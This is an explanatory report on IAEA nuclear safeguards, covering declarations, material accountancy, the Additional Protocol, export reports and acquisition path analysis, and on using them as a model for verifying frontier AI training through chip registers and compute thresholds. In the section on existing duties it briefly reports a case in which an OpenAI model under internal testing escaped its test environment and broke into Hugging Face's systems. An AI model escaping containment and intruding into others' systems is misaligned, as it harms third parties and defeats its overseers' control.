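# IAEA safeguards based on open sources and trade data, and their use as a model for verifying AI development

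## Checking that a declaration is true and that nothing is missing from it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping the promise, using measures it calls safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count, weigh and measure on site. A government with a secret weapons programme will leave it out of the declaration, so since the 1990s analysts at headquarters have also compared declarations with scientific papers, news, satellite images and trade records. Some governments now want an international check on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the IAEA's long experience of looking for omissions is one of the few examples they could draw on. As of December 2026, no international agreement or agency for this exists.

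### The treaty and the accounts

The nuclear promise comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and now has at least 190 member states. Its terms are unequal. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) kept their weapons and agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member agreed, in Article II, never to make or acquire such weapons. In return, these states kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and could expect equipment and know-how from the states that already had them. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament as pillars that support each other. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

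Verification is compulsory for the states without nuclear weapons. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each of them concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, accepting safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) recounts that earlier agreements covered only particular items, often a reactor and its fuel that a supplier had sold on condition of inspection, and that a state could lawfully keep other material outside them. The US Department of Energy counted 175 comprehensive agreements by early 2020.

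Inspectors keep track of material because they cannot measure intentions. A nuclear explosive needs plutonium, or uranium with far more of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in nature. Both are hard to produce, and inspectors can weigh them. The IAEA measures material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%, which a state would have to enrich further. The formal objective of inspection procedures is the "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity, and the deadline depends on how close the material is to use in a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched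 uranium within one month, or three months if it is still inside irradiated fuel. For low-enriched uranium, the deadline is a year.

The basic method is nuclear material accountancy, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator of a plant measures the opening stock, records everything that comes in and goes out, and at intervals measures what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

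Suppose a plant starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, so its books should show 65 kg. If the closing measurement is 64.8 kg, 0.2 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to decide whether ordinary measurement error can explain it. In a small store it probably can't. In a large plant that handles plutonium as powder or solution, a 1% error on 1,000 kg is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore supplement the books with cameras, tamper-indicating seals and samples for laboratory analysis.

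These checks cover only material that the state has declared. Suppose a state declares a single store with thirty cans of plutonium, 2 kg in each. Inspectors count thirty cans, check the seals, measure some of the cans and find 2 kg in each one. The declaration is correct, because what it lists is accurate. Now suppose the state also keeps 10 kg of plutonium, enough for a weapon, in a shed 200 km away, having separated it from reactor fuel that it never reported. The declaration is still correct, but it is not complete. Inspectors could return to the store every week for ten years and get the same result.

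Correctness and completeness thus need different kinds of evidence. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the sites a state has declared, but to test completeness they must first find a reason to suspect that an undeclared site exists. Checks on declared facilities and material give some indirect evidence about completeness. Inspectors at research reactors look for signs that the operator has irradiated undeclared uranium there, and the IAEA matches one state's report of a shipment against another's report of its receipt. Neither check will detect a hidden programme that gets nothing from declared facilities and sends nothing to them.

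### Iraq and the search for what is missing

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors went there regularly and reported nothing wrong. In its public statement for 1990, the IAEA said it had detected no event that would indicate the diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material. The wording had hardly changed since 1979. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency wide rights of access throughout the country, and inspectors found a large clandestine weapons programme. Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, lists work on four ways of enriching uranium (electromagnetic, centrifuge, laser and chemical) and on laboratory-scale plutonium separation. He also cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon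 by the autumn of 1993 if nobody had found the programme.

Carlson and his co-authors, who together had a century of experience with safeguards inside and outside the IAEA, attributed the failure to the agency's methods. It had no procedure for detecting a wholly undeclared programme without obvious links to declared facilities. It had the legal power to request access to other places through a special inspection, but it needed information about where to look and had none it could act on. In its statement for 1991, the IAEA admitted that states could break their agreements without detection, particularly at places they had not declared.

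Whether the agency had always been entitled to look for omissions was disputed. Mayhew argues that it had, because the agreements cover "all" material, and that the old concentration on declared facilities was a habit of practice. Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards expert whom he interviewed, sees more of a gap between the agreements' principles, which allow such checks, and their detailed procedures, which the drafters inherited from the older facility-by-facility system. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency, settled the official position in February 1992 by affirming that safeguards under comprehensive agreements extend to undeclared material. The need to look for omissions became clear again that year, when inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's first declaration.

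Inspectors with a right to look still need to know where to look, and the reform that followed was mostly about information. The IAEA launched it in 1993 as Programme 93+2, aiming to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The staff sorted their proposals by legal authority. Part I covered measures the agency could already take under existing agreements: analysing all safeguards-relevant information about a state, obtaining the designs of new plants earlier, taking environmental samples at declared facilities (traces of dust can reveal unreported work) and inspecting without notice. The Board let this part go ahead in June 1995. Part II needed new consent from states and became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that concludes an Additional Protocol tells the IAEA much more about its nuclear work and trade, and accepts short-notice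 visits, called complementary access, to places beyond its declared nuclear facilities.

The protocol is voluntary, but most states with nuclear facilities have adopted it. Carlson and his colleagues counted 63 states in 2020 that had both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities, and 54 of them had an Additional Protocol in force. Five had not negotiated one. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA reports that it found no indication that declared material was diverted. If an Additional Protocol is also in force, the agency can draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. According to Mayhew, the agency usually takes four to ten years to first reach that conclusion for a state.

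The broader conclusion means that after a thorough search the IAEA found no indication of undeclared material or activities, which is weaker than proof that there are none. Nobody can inspect every building in a country, so the value of the finding depends on how likely the search was to detect undeclared material or activities if they existed. In a 1945 declaration, one of the earliest official texts on the subject, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada warned that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a state bent on aggression from producing atomic weapons.

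What makes the search worth anything is that the information comes from several independent places. In *Information collection and evaluation*, the IAEA divides it into three streams:

- Information from the state itself: accounting reports, notices of transfers, plant designs and, under an Additional Protocol, wider declarations about its nuclear activities.
- Results of the agency's own work, in the field and at headquarters, such as measurements, samples and the evaluation of the accounts.
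- Everything else that bears on safeguards. This includes government documents, operators' publications, scientific literature, commercial satellite images and what other states or organisations volunteer.

Analysts first check whether the state's information is consistent with itself, then whether it fits what the agency has found, and then whether it fits the outside material. If they find a mismatch, they ask the state about it and may follow up with a visit. In the invented example, the accounts for the thirty cans would never reveal the shed. A paper by the state's own chemists on separating plutonium might, if the state had declared no such work, and so might a lorry track on a satellite image. The IAEA says that the state's own information makes up the great majority of what it uses, and that material from third parties is a very small part. The check on completeness therefore depends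 on comparing the state's own information with a small amount of outside evidence.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, named this approach in October 2001, when he spoke of the promise of "a smart, information driven, non-discriminatory system". Mayhew traces the phrase to the expanding role of information analysis in the late 1990s. John Carlson, the first author of the 2020 paper, told him that the agency's advisory group on safeguards had discussed it as a substitute for "risk-informed", a standard term in nuclear safety that might have suggested subjective judgement in the more political field of safeguards. The new term attracted much the same suspicion, and the IAEA later dropped it but kept the practice.

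### What a secret AI programme would be

Whether any of this could work for AI depends on what inspectors would be looking for. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers train such a model by having computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Ordinary processors are far too slow, so developers use data centres that link thousands of AI accelerators, chips designed to do very many multiplications at once.

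The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. For example, 20,000 accelerators that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. With 2,000 of the same chips the run would take nearly three years, and with 200,000 it would take ten days. A rule about training compute is therefore also, indirectly, a rule about how many accelerators somebody has and how long they run. The nuclear comparison is attractive because accelerators are physical objects that an inspector could count. Carlson and his colleagues suppose that the NPT's drafters tied safeguards to nuclear material for a similar reason, since inspectors could verify it and no nuclear weapon exists without it.

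The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is eight kilograms, and that figure will still be about right in fifty years. But an AI equivalent would need repeated revision, because the compute needed for a given level of ability has kept falling as training methods improve.

Verification would require a state to make two promises. The first is to keep within a limit, for example that nobody under its jurisdiction will train a model with more than a set amount of compute, either at all or without agreed safety tests. The second is to declare relevant facilities and activities, for example every data centre with more than a set number of accelerators and every training run above some lower compute threshold. Inspectors would have no list to check without these declarations, which would make the work visible but would not forbid any of it without a limit.

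Given both promises, a secret frontier AI programme is one in which the government, or anyone under its jurisdiction, trains a model at or near the frontier using facilities or runs that the state was obliged to declare and did not. The training could take place in an undeclared data centre, as in the Iraqi case, or in a declared one under cover of a harmless declared job. The NPT's phrase about activities under a state's control "anywhere" would matter even more for AI than for uranium, because a laboratory can rent accelerators in another country and use them remotely without moving anything across a border.

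The nuclear system depends on the difference between banned activities and undeclared ones. The NPT bans states without nuclear weapons from making them. It does not ban uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power stations, and it allows some military uses of nuclear material, such as powering submarines. But a state that enriches uranium in a plant it has hidden from the IAEA breaks its safeguards agreement. Inspectors can therefore establish a violation years before there is a weapon, and without proving what the state intended. In its statement for 1991, for example, the IAEA charged Iraq with failing to declare certain nuclear activities and to place all relevant material under safeguards.

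A hypothetical AI agreement might limit training runs to 10²⁷ operations and require states to declare every run above 10²⁵. A hidden run of 10²⁶ would violate the duty to declare, although the same run would be lawful if declared. A hidden run of 10²⁸, the case people fear, would violate both the duty to declare and the limit. If a state announced a run of 10²⁸, it would still violate the limit, but the announcement itself would reveal the violation. The practices the IAEA developed after 1991 are relevant only to hidden runs, and they apply as much to those of 10²⁶ as to those of 10²⁸, because the two may look alike from outside. If a state has made no such commitments, training a model in secret is not a violation, and companies routinely keep such secrets.

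### Where governments stood in December 2026

No international agreement contains either promise, but governments and companies signed several texts in the autumn of 2026. The useful question about each is who would check whom.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page voluntary pact, which President Trump called "morally binding", with controls that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies agree to police themselves. The accord places no obligation on the United States towards other countries and lets no other country inspect the companies.

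The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments include France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but neither the United States nor China. The signatories name verification among the areas where results are urgent, but commit themselves instead to a common framework for evaluating models, shared reports of serious incidents, and safety standards overseen by national authorities. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate", which leaves considerable discretion over when to do so. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the complaint of the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth. The declaration provides no means of finding secret programmes, since no signatory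 state agrees to declare anything to the others or to let anyone check.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for more. In September he warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify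 risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These requests do not bind governments, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

In these texts, "verify" mostly refers to testing a model for dangerous abilities. Such a test needs a model that someone has handed over. Like the measurement of the thirty cans, it can show that a developer's account of a known model is accurate, but it cannot reveal a model that nobody has mentioned.

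The proposal that autumn closest to the IAEA's task came in an appeal of 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. In it, leaders and ministers of 20 states and the President of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. Their absence creates a difference from the nuclear case that no inspection technique will remove. The NPT's compulsory inspections apply to the states that gave up nuclear weapons, not to those that had them, whereas an agreement on frontier AI that left out the countries at the frontier would have very little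 to verify.

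## What states declare, and what an AI declaration would have to contain

Outside information shows a breach only when it contradicts what a state has declared or had a duty to declare. Suppose the countries at the frontier have signed an agreement, and an analyst spots a large new building with its own substation on a satellite image, then reads in the local press that it holds 30,000 AI accelerators. If the government has declared twelve data centres and this is a thirteenth, the finding is evidence of a breach, and the analyst can ask why the site was not declared. If the government had not agreed to declare anything, the finding would show only that the data centre exists.

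Some bans work without declarations. Any nuclear explosion breaks a test ban, and foreign seismologists can recognise one without being told about it. Training an AI model gives no such signal. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

A comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state to account for its nuclear material and supply the designs of plants that use it. Article 2 of the Model Additional Protocol extends this duty to related work and industry. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain each paragraph of the article and how analysts use the answers.

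The declaration starts with research, because engineers can develop a centrifuge, which enriches uranium gas by spinning it, to an advanced stage without using any uranium. Inspectors who tracked only nuclear material would learn of the work late. So the state describes every fuel-cycle research project without nuclear material that it funds, authorises or controls, anywhere in the world. For purely private research, it must make "every reasonable effort" to do the same, but only for work on enrichment, reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) and some waste treatment. Basic science is exempt. The guidelines suggest asking whether successful research would have a direct application, and whether that application would serve one of the listed processes. Measuring reaction rates for a reprocessing method passes both tests, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope does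 not.

Annex I of the protocol lists fifteen activities, nearly all of them manufacturing, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, nuclear-grade graphite or heavy water. The state reports where each one takes place and on what scale. If a workshop has made 2,000 rotor tubes and the only declared enrichment plant contains 500 centrifuges, the analyst can ask about the other 1,500 tubes. Analysts can make a similar but rougher comparison for uranium. The state reports each mine's location, status and capacity, along with national output for the year, and analysts compare the uranium mined with the stocks, exports and fuel in the accounts.

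The state also describes every building on a nuclear site and supplies a map, because a government might put secret work next to declared work to share its staff and services. Analysts can use the map's coordinates to match the declared buildings to a satellite image and check whether the declaration omits any. The state also submits its approved plans for the next ten years, which help analysts judge whether its present research and purchases make sense.

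Every quarter, a state reports each export of the equipment and materials listed in Annex II, which are made specially for nuclear use. It gives the quantity, the date and the address where the buyer will use the item. Importing states do not report routinely, but must confirm a particular import if the IAEA asks.

The first set of declarations is due 180 days after the protocol enters into force, with updates by 15 May each year and export reports within 60 days of each quarter's end. A state that exported nothing still has to send in the form, with "Nothing to declare" written on it. Later evidence can prove that statement false, whereas a missing form might be an oversight. A government hiding a centrifuge plant may have to leave out the research, the rotor workshop, the building and the plans, and evidence of any one of these could contradict its declaration. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening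 the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had a protocol in force in June 2025, while 47 had a safeguards agreement without one.

### The voluntary reporting scheme

Export reports began as a voluntary scheme. After inspectors in Iraq discovered how much the secret programme relied on foreign equipment, the IAEA's staff proposed in February 1992 that states be required to report nuclear exports and let the agency verify the reports. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) recounts that the staff had dropped verification by June, but the Board still would not accept a universal duty to report. In February 1993 it instead invited states to report. The list of items to report came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries that coordinate their controls.

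According to the IAEA's report for 2022, 35 states and the European Union had joined the voluntary reporting scheme, but few states had sent any reports. This is weaker evidence against voluntary reporting than it seems, because the protocol had by then made the same reports compulsory for most exporters. A more serious problem is that a participant who leaves out a shipment has not broken any commitment, so an analyst who notices the gap can't do much about it. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, acknowledged in 1997 that the scheme was limited because it was voluntary and not all states took part.

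The scheme did make the protocol easier to negotiate, though. Governments adopted its list as Annex II with little debate. They argued at length over Annex I, which was new, and eventually left out tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, because they could not agree. A voluntary AI register might help in the same way, by settling units and formats before anyone had to negotiate obligations.

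### Following one shipment

Suppose a company ships 40 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite abroad on 10 April. Graphite slows neutrons, and a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The exporting state includes the shipment in its report for April to June, which is due by 29 August.

An analyst then compares the entry with the importing state's declarations. The state's only reactors use ordinary water, its research list and ten-year plan don't mention graphite reactors, and the buyer's address lies outside every declared site. This proves nothing, because industry buys very pure graphite for other purposes. In the specimen declaration the IAEA wrote to guide states, almost all of a factory's output goes to non-nuclear customers. But nothing in the importing state's declared nuclear work explains a purchase of 40 tonnes.

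The IAEA asks the importing state to confirm the import, and the state has 60 days to reply. The state may name a steelworks and a use that analysts can check. It may answer "not received", which means that the exporter's record is wrong, the goods went somewhere else, or the importing state is lying. Or it may confirm the delivery without a good explanation. Goodman and Stern write that the IAEA can then send a letter asking for clarification, send another asking the state to resolve an inconsistency, and request complementary access to the address.

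If the importing state had no Additional Protocol, the IAEA would still receive the exporter's report. Goodman and Stern value such reports most for states about which the agency knows little. But the importing state would have made no Article 2 declaration of workshops, research or plans for an analyst to compare with the shipment.

The procedure is slow. If the IAEA sends its question in mid-September, the answer is due in mid-November, seven months after the graphite left port. That is tolerable for a reactor that takes years to build. But the training run on 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example takes only 100 days, so an AI version with the same timetable would often uncover a run only after it had finished.

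### A draft for AI

An AI declaration needs entries that a government can compile and that outsiders have some means of testing. A workable first draft might contain these:

- Chips: the number, type, owner and address of the accelerators in every cluster above a set size, with additions and losses since the last report.
- Data centres: for each, a site map, the operator, the power supply and the main customers.
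- Training runs: for each run above a compute threshold, the developer, the place, the dates, the number of chips and the estimated total compute. This has to include runs that the state's own companies carry out on rented chips abroad, and the protocol's rule on state-backed nuclear research "carried out anywhere" offers a precedent.
- Manufacture: the factories that make accelerators and their specialised memory, with output.
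- Exports: each shipment's type, quantity and final address, and a duty on the importing state to confirm arrival.

Analysts could balance chips much as they balance plutonium. Suppose a state begins the year with 400,000 accelerators, makes 50,000, imports 150,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 20,000. It should have 550,000. If its declared sites hold 500,000, then 50,000 are missing, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution, so measurement error could not explain the gap. The state could still claim that the missing chips are in thousands of small clusters below the reporting threshold. The higher the threshold, the more missing chips it could explain this way.

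Training runs can't be checked by balancing a stock, as plutonium can. Diverting plutonium leaves a shortfall, but an accelerator used for a secret run in March is still in its rack in April, and the operator can say it was serving customers. Verifying declared runs would therefore require some check on what the chips were doing, as well as a list of them.

### Existing duties and a draft treaty

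The closest existing duty to declare is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model to be as capable as the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, a guide to that part of the Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of it becoming clear that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models by other criteria. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's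 first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. These requests are a fair domestic parallel to the IAEA's letters asking for clarification.

The Act is a weak tool for finding secret programmes, because their models are not for sale. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. Zhang Ying's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, describes a case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the model internally and did not plan to release it, so lawyers can dispute whether the Act's duties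 applied.

Zhang finds that some American state laws go a little further in covering AI development. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for retraining towards a model's total, and an Illinois law names development among the activities it regulates. But the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys its model. Like the European rules, these laws govern companies and give a foreign government nothing to check.

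*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes much closer to an AI counterpart of the protocol. The institute is an American organisation that wants to halt the race to AI far beyond human ability. The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate it. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to report it, give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would face no oversight.

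Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The state's register would list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

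| | Additional Protocol | EU AI Act | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | States | Companies | States |
| What starts the duty | Listed activities and items | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or a run above 10²² FLOP |
| First deadline | 180 days after entry into force | Two weeks after crossing the threshold, or after learning that the model will | 120 days for the chip register; before the start for a run |
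| Updates | Yearly | For each new model | Every 90 days for the register |
| Transfers | Exports, within 60 days of the quarter's end | No duty for chips | 14 days before any move of chips, with approval |

The advance notice in the last row addresses the delay in the graphite example, but it requires a large apparatus for approving shipments. The bans are far stricter than anything in force. In Europe, a company that has notified the Commission can lawfully sell a model trained with ten times the compute that the draft permits. The register does not depend on the bans, so governments that rejected a halt could still adopt the rules for clusters, transfers and updates, with whatever limit on training they could agree on.

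### Companies and armed forces

Nearly every fact in such a declaration would come from companies. Nuclear safeguards face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and governments address it through domestic law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires private firms to file annual reports on the civil nuclear work that the protocol covers, as well as forms confirming imports. An AI agreement would need similar national laws before it could work. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners report their clusters to the national authorities, which compare the reports with the sales records of chip and server makers. Cloud providers are harder to cover. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but may not know what the customer computes, and the customer may be in a third country.

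A gap in the declaration could also mean that a company had deceived its own government. The protocol allows for this by requiring states to make only "every reasonable effort" to report private research. In AI, that standard would cover almost the whole industry, and a government shielding a favoured company could claim it had tried. It seems better to make the state fully responsible for declaring every large cluster on its territory, which its officials can find and count, and to require only reasonable effort in reporting what customers do with rented chips.

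Government and military clusters raise a more political problem. States with nuclear weapons negotiated narrower protocols than other states. The UK government declares fuel-cycle research only if it is done for, done with or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons, so purely British work is left out. The IAEA (2014) described India's protocol as providing for declarations of exports of certain uranium and thorium materials and of listed equipment. If the United States and China copied these terms for AI, each could lawfully leave its most secret clusters out of its declaration, and the other would learn nothing from an omission.

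Scher and colleagues exempt nobody, but they would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union, in the START I treaty of 1991, exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. At the time, each side already knew a good deal about the other's forces, and a missile's location revealed little about how to build it. A declaration that gave only a cluster's address and chip count would disclose something similar. Access to the code and data of a military training run, which the draft also requires, would disclose much more, and neither government seems likely to agree to it.

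### Old chips and shrinking thresholds

Companies and governments already own millions of accelerators that they had no duty to register when they bought them. Scher and colleagues want these checked too, although checking only new chips would be simpler and the old stock would gradually matter less, since accelerators are typically used for a few years. They think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's total they become. They propose that governments reconstruct past purchases from several years of sales records and pay owners who bring their chips into monitored facilities. They expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A first register would thus cover large clusters reliably but miss some small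 ones. The IAEA also had to work from opening inventories that it could not take on trust, and North Korea's first declaration shows how much a careful check of one can reveal.

The threshold for training runs will also have to change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²² in a little over six, which 16 H100s could perform in a week. A single advance can reduce the compute needed even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of seven.

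Negotiators of the Additional Protocol foresaw a milder form of this and wrote a simplified procedure for updating the annexes. The Board can amend them on the advice of an expert group, and the changes take effect four months later. Goodman and Stern found that by 2023, 26 years later, nobody had made a formal proposal to use the procedure, which had come to look like a major hurdle. Annex II still reproduced the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of April 1994, which the Group had since revised many times.

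The same could happen to an AI threshold, and faster. The European Commission already describes its figure of 10²⁵ as under review. Under the November 2025 draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If a threshold fell every year unless the parties voted to stop it, those who wanted to keep it high would have to win a vote, but the threshold would also cover smaller developers each year. Scher and colleagues warn that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and a register of data centres would not help. This is the main reason they want to restrict research on better training methods as well as the chips.

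## Working out the routes a secret programme could take

Analysts have to know what a hidden programme would consist of to notice what a declaration leaves out. IAEA staff keep a catalogue of every known process for making weapons-usable material, with the signs each one leaves, and use it to work out which routes a particular state could take.

### A catalogue of processes and their signs

The IAEA calls this catalogue the physical model, although it is a set of documents. Agency staff and experts from member states wrote the first eight volumes during the reforms that followed the discoveries in Iraq. According to Boyer, Disser and colleagues, in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*'s *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018), the volumes follow the nuclear fuel cycle, the industrial steps uranium passes through: mining, conversion into other chemical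 forms, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing. Further volumes cover heavy water, spent fuel, waste and work in heavily shielded rooms. Each volume describes the different processes that can carry out its step, so the enrichment volume covers gas centrifuges and gaseous diffusion separately.

Every account has the same ten sections: a general description, specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment (which also has ordinary industrial uses), non-nuclear materials, nuclear materials, research and training, other observable signs, by-products, the end product, and the relevance of the process to weapons. Each sign, or indicator, is rated strong, medium or weak.

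A gas centrifuge, for example, spins uranium hexafluoride (UF₆) gas in a thin tube. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of them. The table sorts some signs of a centrifuge programme by section. Its last column is illustrative and does not reproduce the IAEA's ratings.

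| Section | Sign | How closely it points to centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed equipment | Finished rotor tubes | Very closely, as they have almost no other use |
| Dual-use equipment | A filament winding machine, which wraps carbon fibre into tubes | Loosely, as factories also make gas tanks and pipes with it |
| Non-nuclear material | Maraging steel, a very strong alloy | Loosely, as aircraft makers buy it too |
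| Nuclear material | UF₆ | Partly, as other enrichment processes use it |

Experts disagree on what the ratings mean. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) defines them as measures of how specific an indicator is to one process. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which a strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither.

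The difference affects what an analyst can conclude. A carbon-fibre rotor tube is close to proof that somebody is building centrifuges, but a state can build them without carbon fibre. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* records that Iran's IR-1 centrifuge has aluminium rotors and maraging-steel bellows. The carbon-fibre tube is therefore sufficient but not necessary evidence, a combination the stricter scale doesn't include. Failing to find carbon fibre is not evidence against a centrifuge programme, but establishing that a state has no UF₆ would be.

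Reed and Feldman want to score each indicator separately on how specific it is to a process, how necessary it is to that process, and how much it matters to safeguards in general. UF₆ would score low on specificity but high on general importance, because inspectors would want to know about any unexplained UF₆.

They also want to arrange each account by phase. For example, a filament winding machine makes centrifuge parts, so an analyst should expect to find one in a workshop before the plant opens, not on the plant's operating floor. The existing volumes concentrate on industrial-scale plants, so they are better suited to declared sites than to searching for a programme still in the laboratory.

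### From processes to routes

Few states could use every process in the physical model, so acquisition path analysis narrows it to those a particular state could use. The IAEA (2014) defines this analysis as a structured method for analysing the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon. The analysis ends when the material is ready, so it does not cover the weapon's design, and analysts do not judge whether the state wants a weapon. The method was partly a response to how inspectors had worked since the late 1980s. They followed a list of required activities for each type of plant, and the IAEA found that they had come to focus more on completing the list than on what the activities should detect.

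Renda and colleagues set out the agency's procedure in four stages:

1. Analysts gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear work.
2. They list the plausible routes. Each step of a route is one of five kinds: producing raw uranium or thorium at home, diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, processing material at a hidden plant, or importing material secretly. A route is plausible if the state could use it to obtain a significant quantity within five years.
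3. They judge how capable the state is of carrying out each step.
4. They estimate how long the whole route would take.

The easier and faster a route, the more effort inspectors devote to it, although other features of the state also influence the plan.

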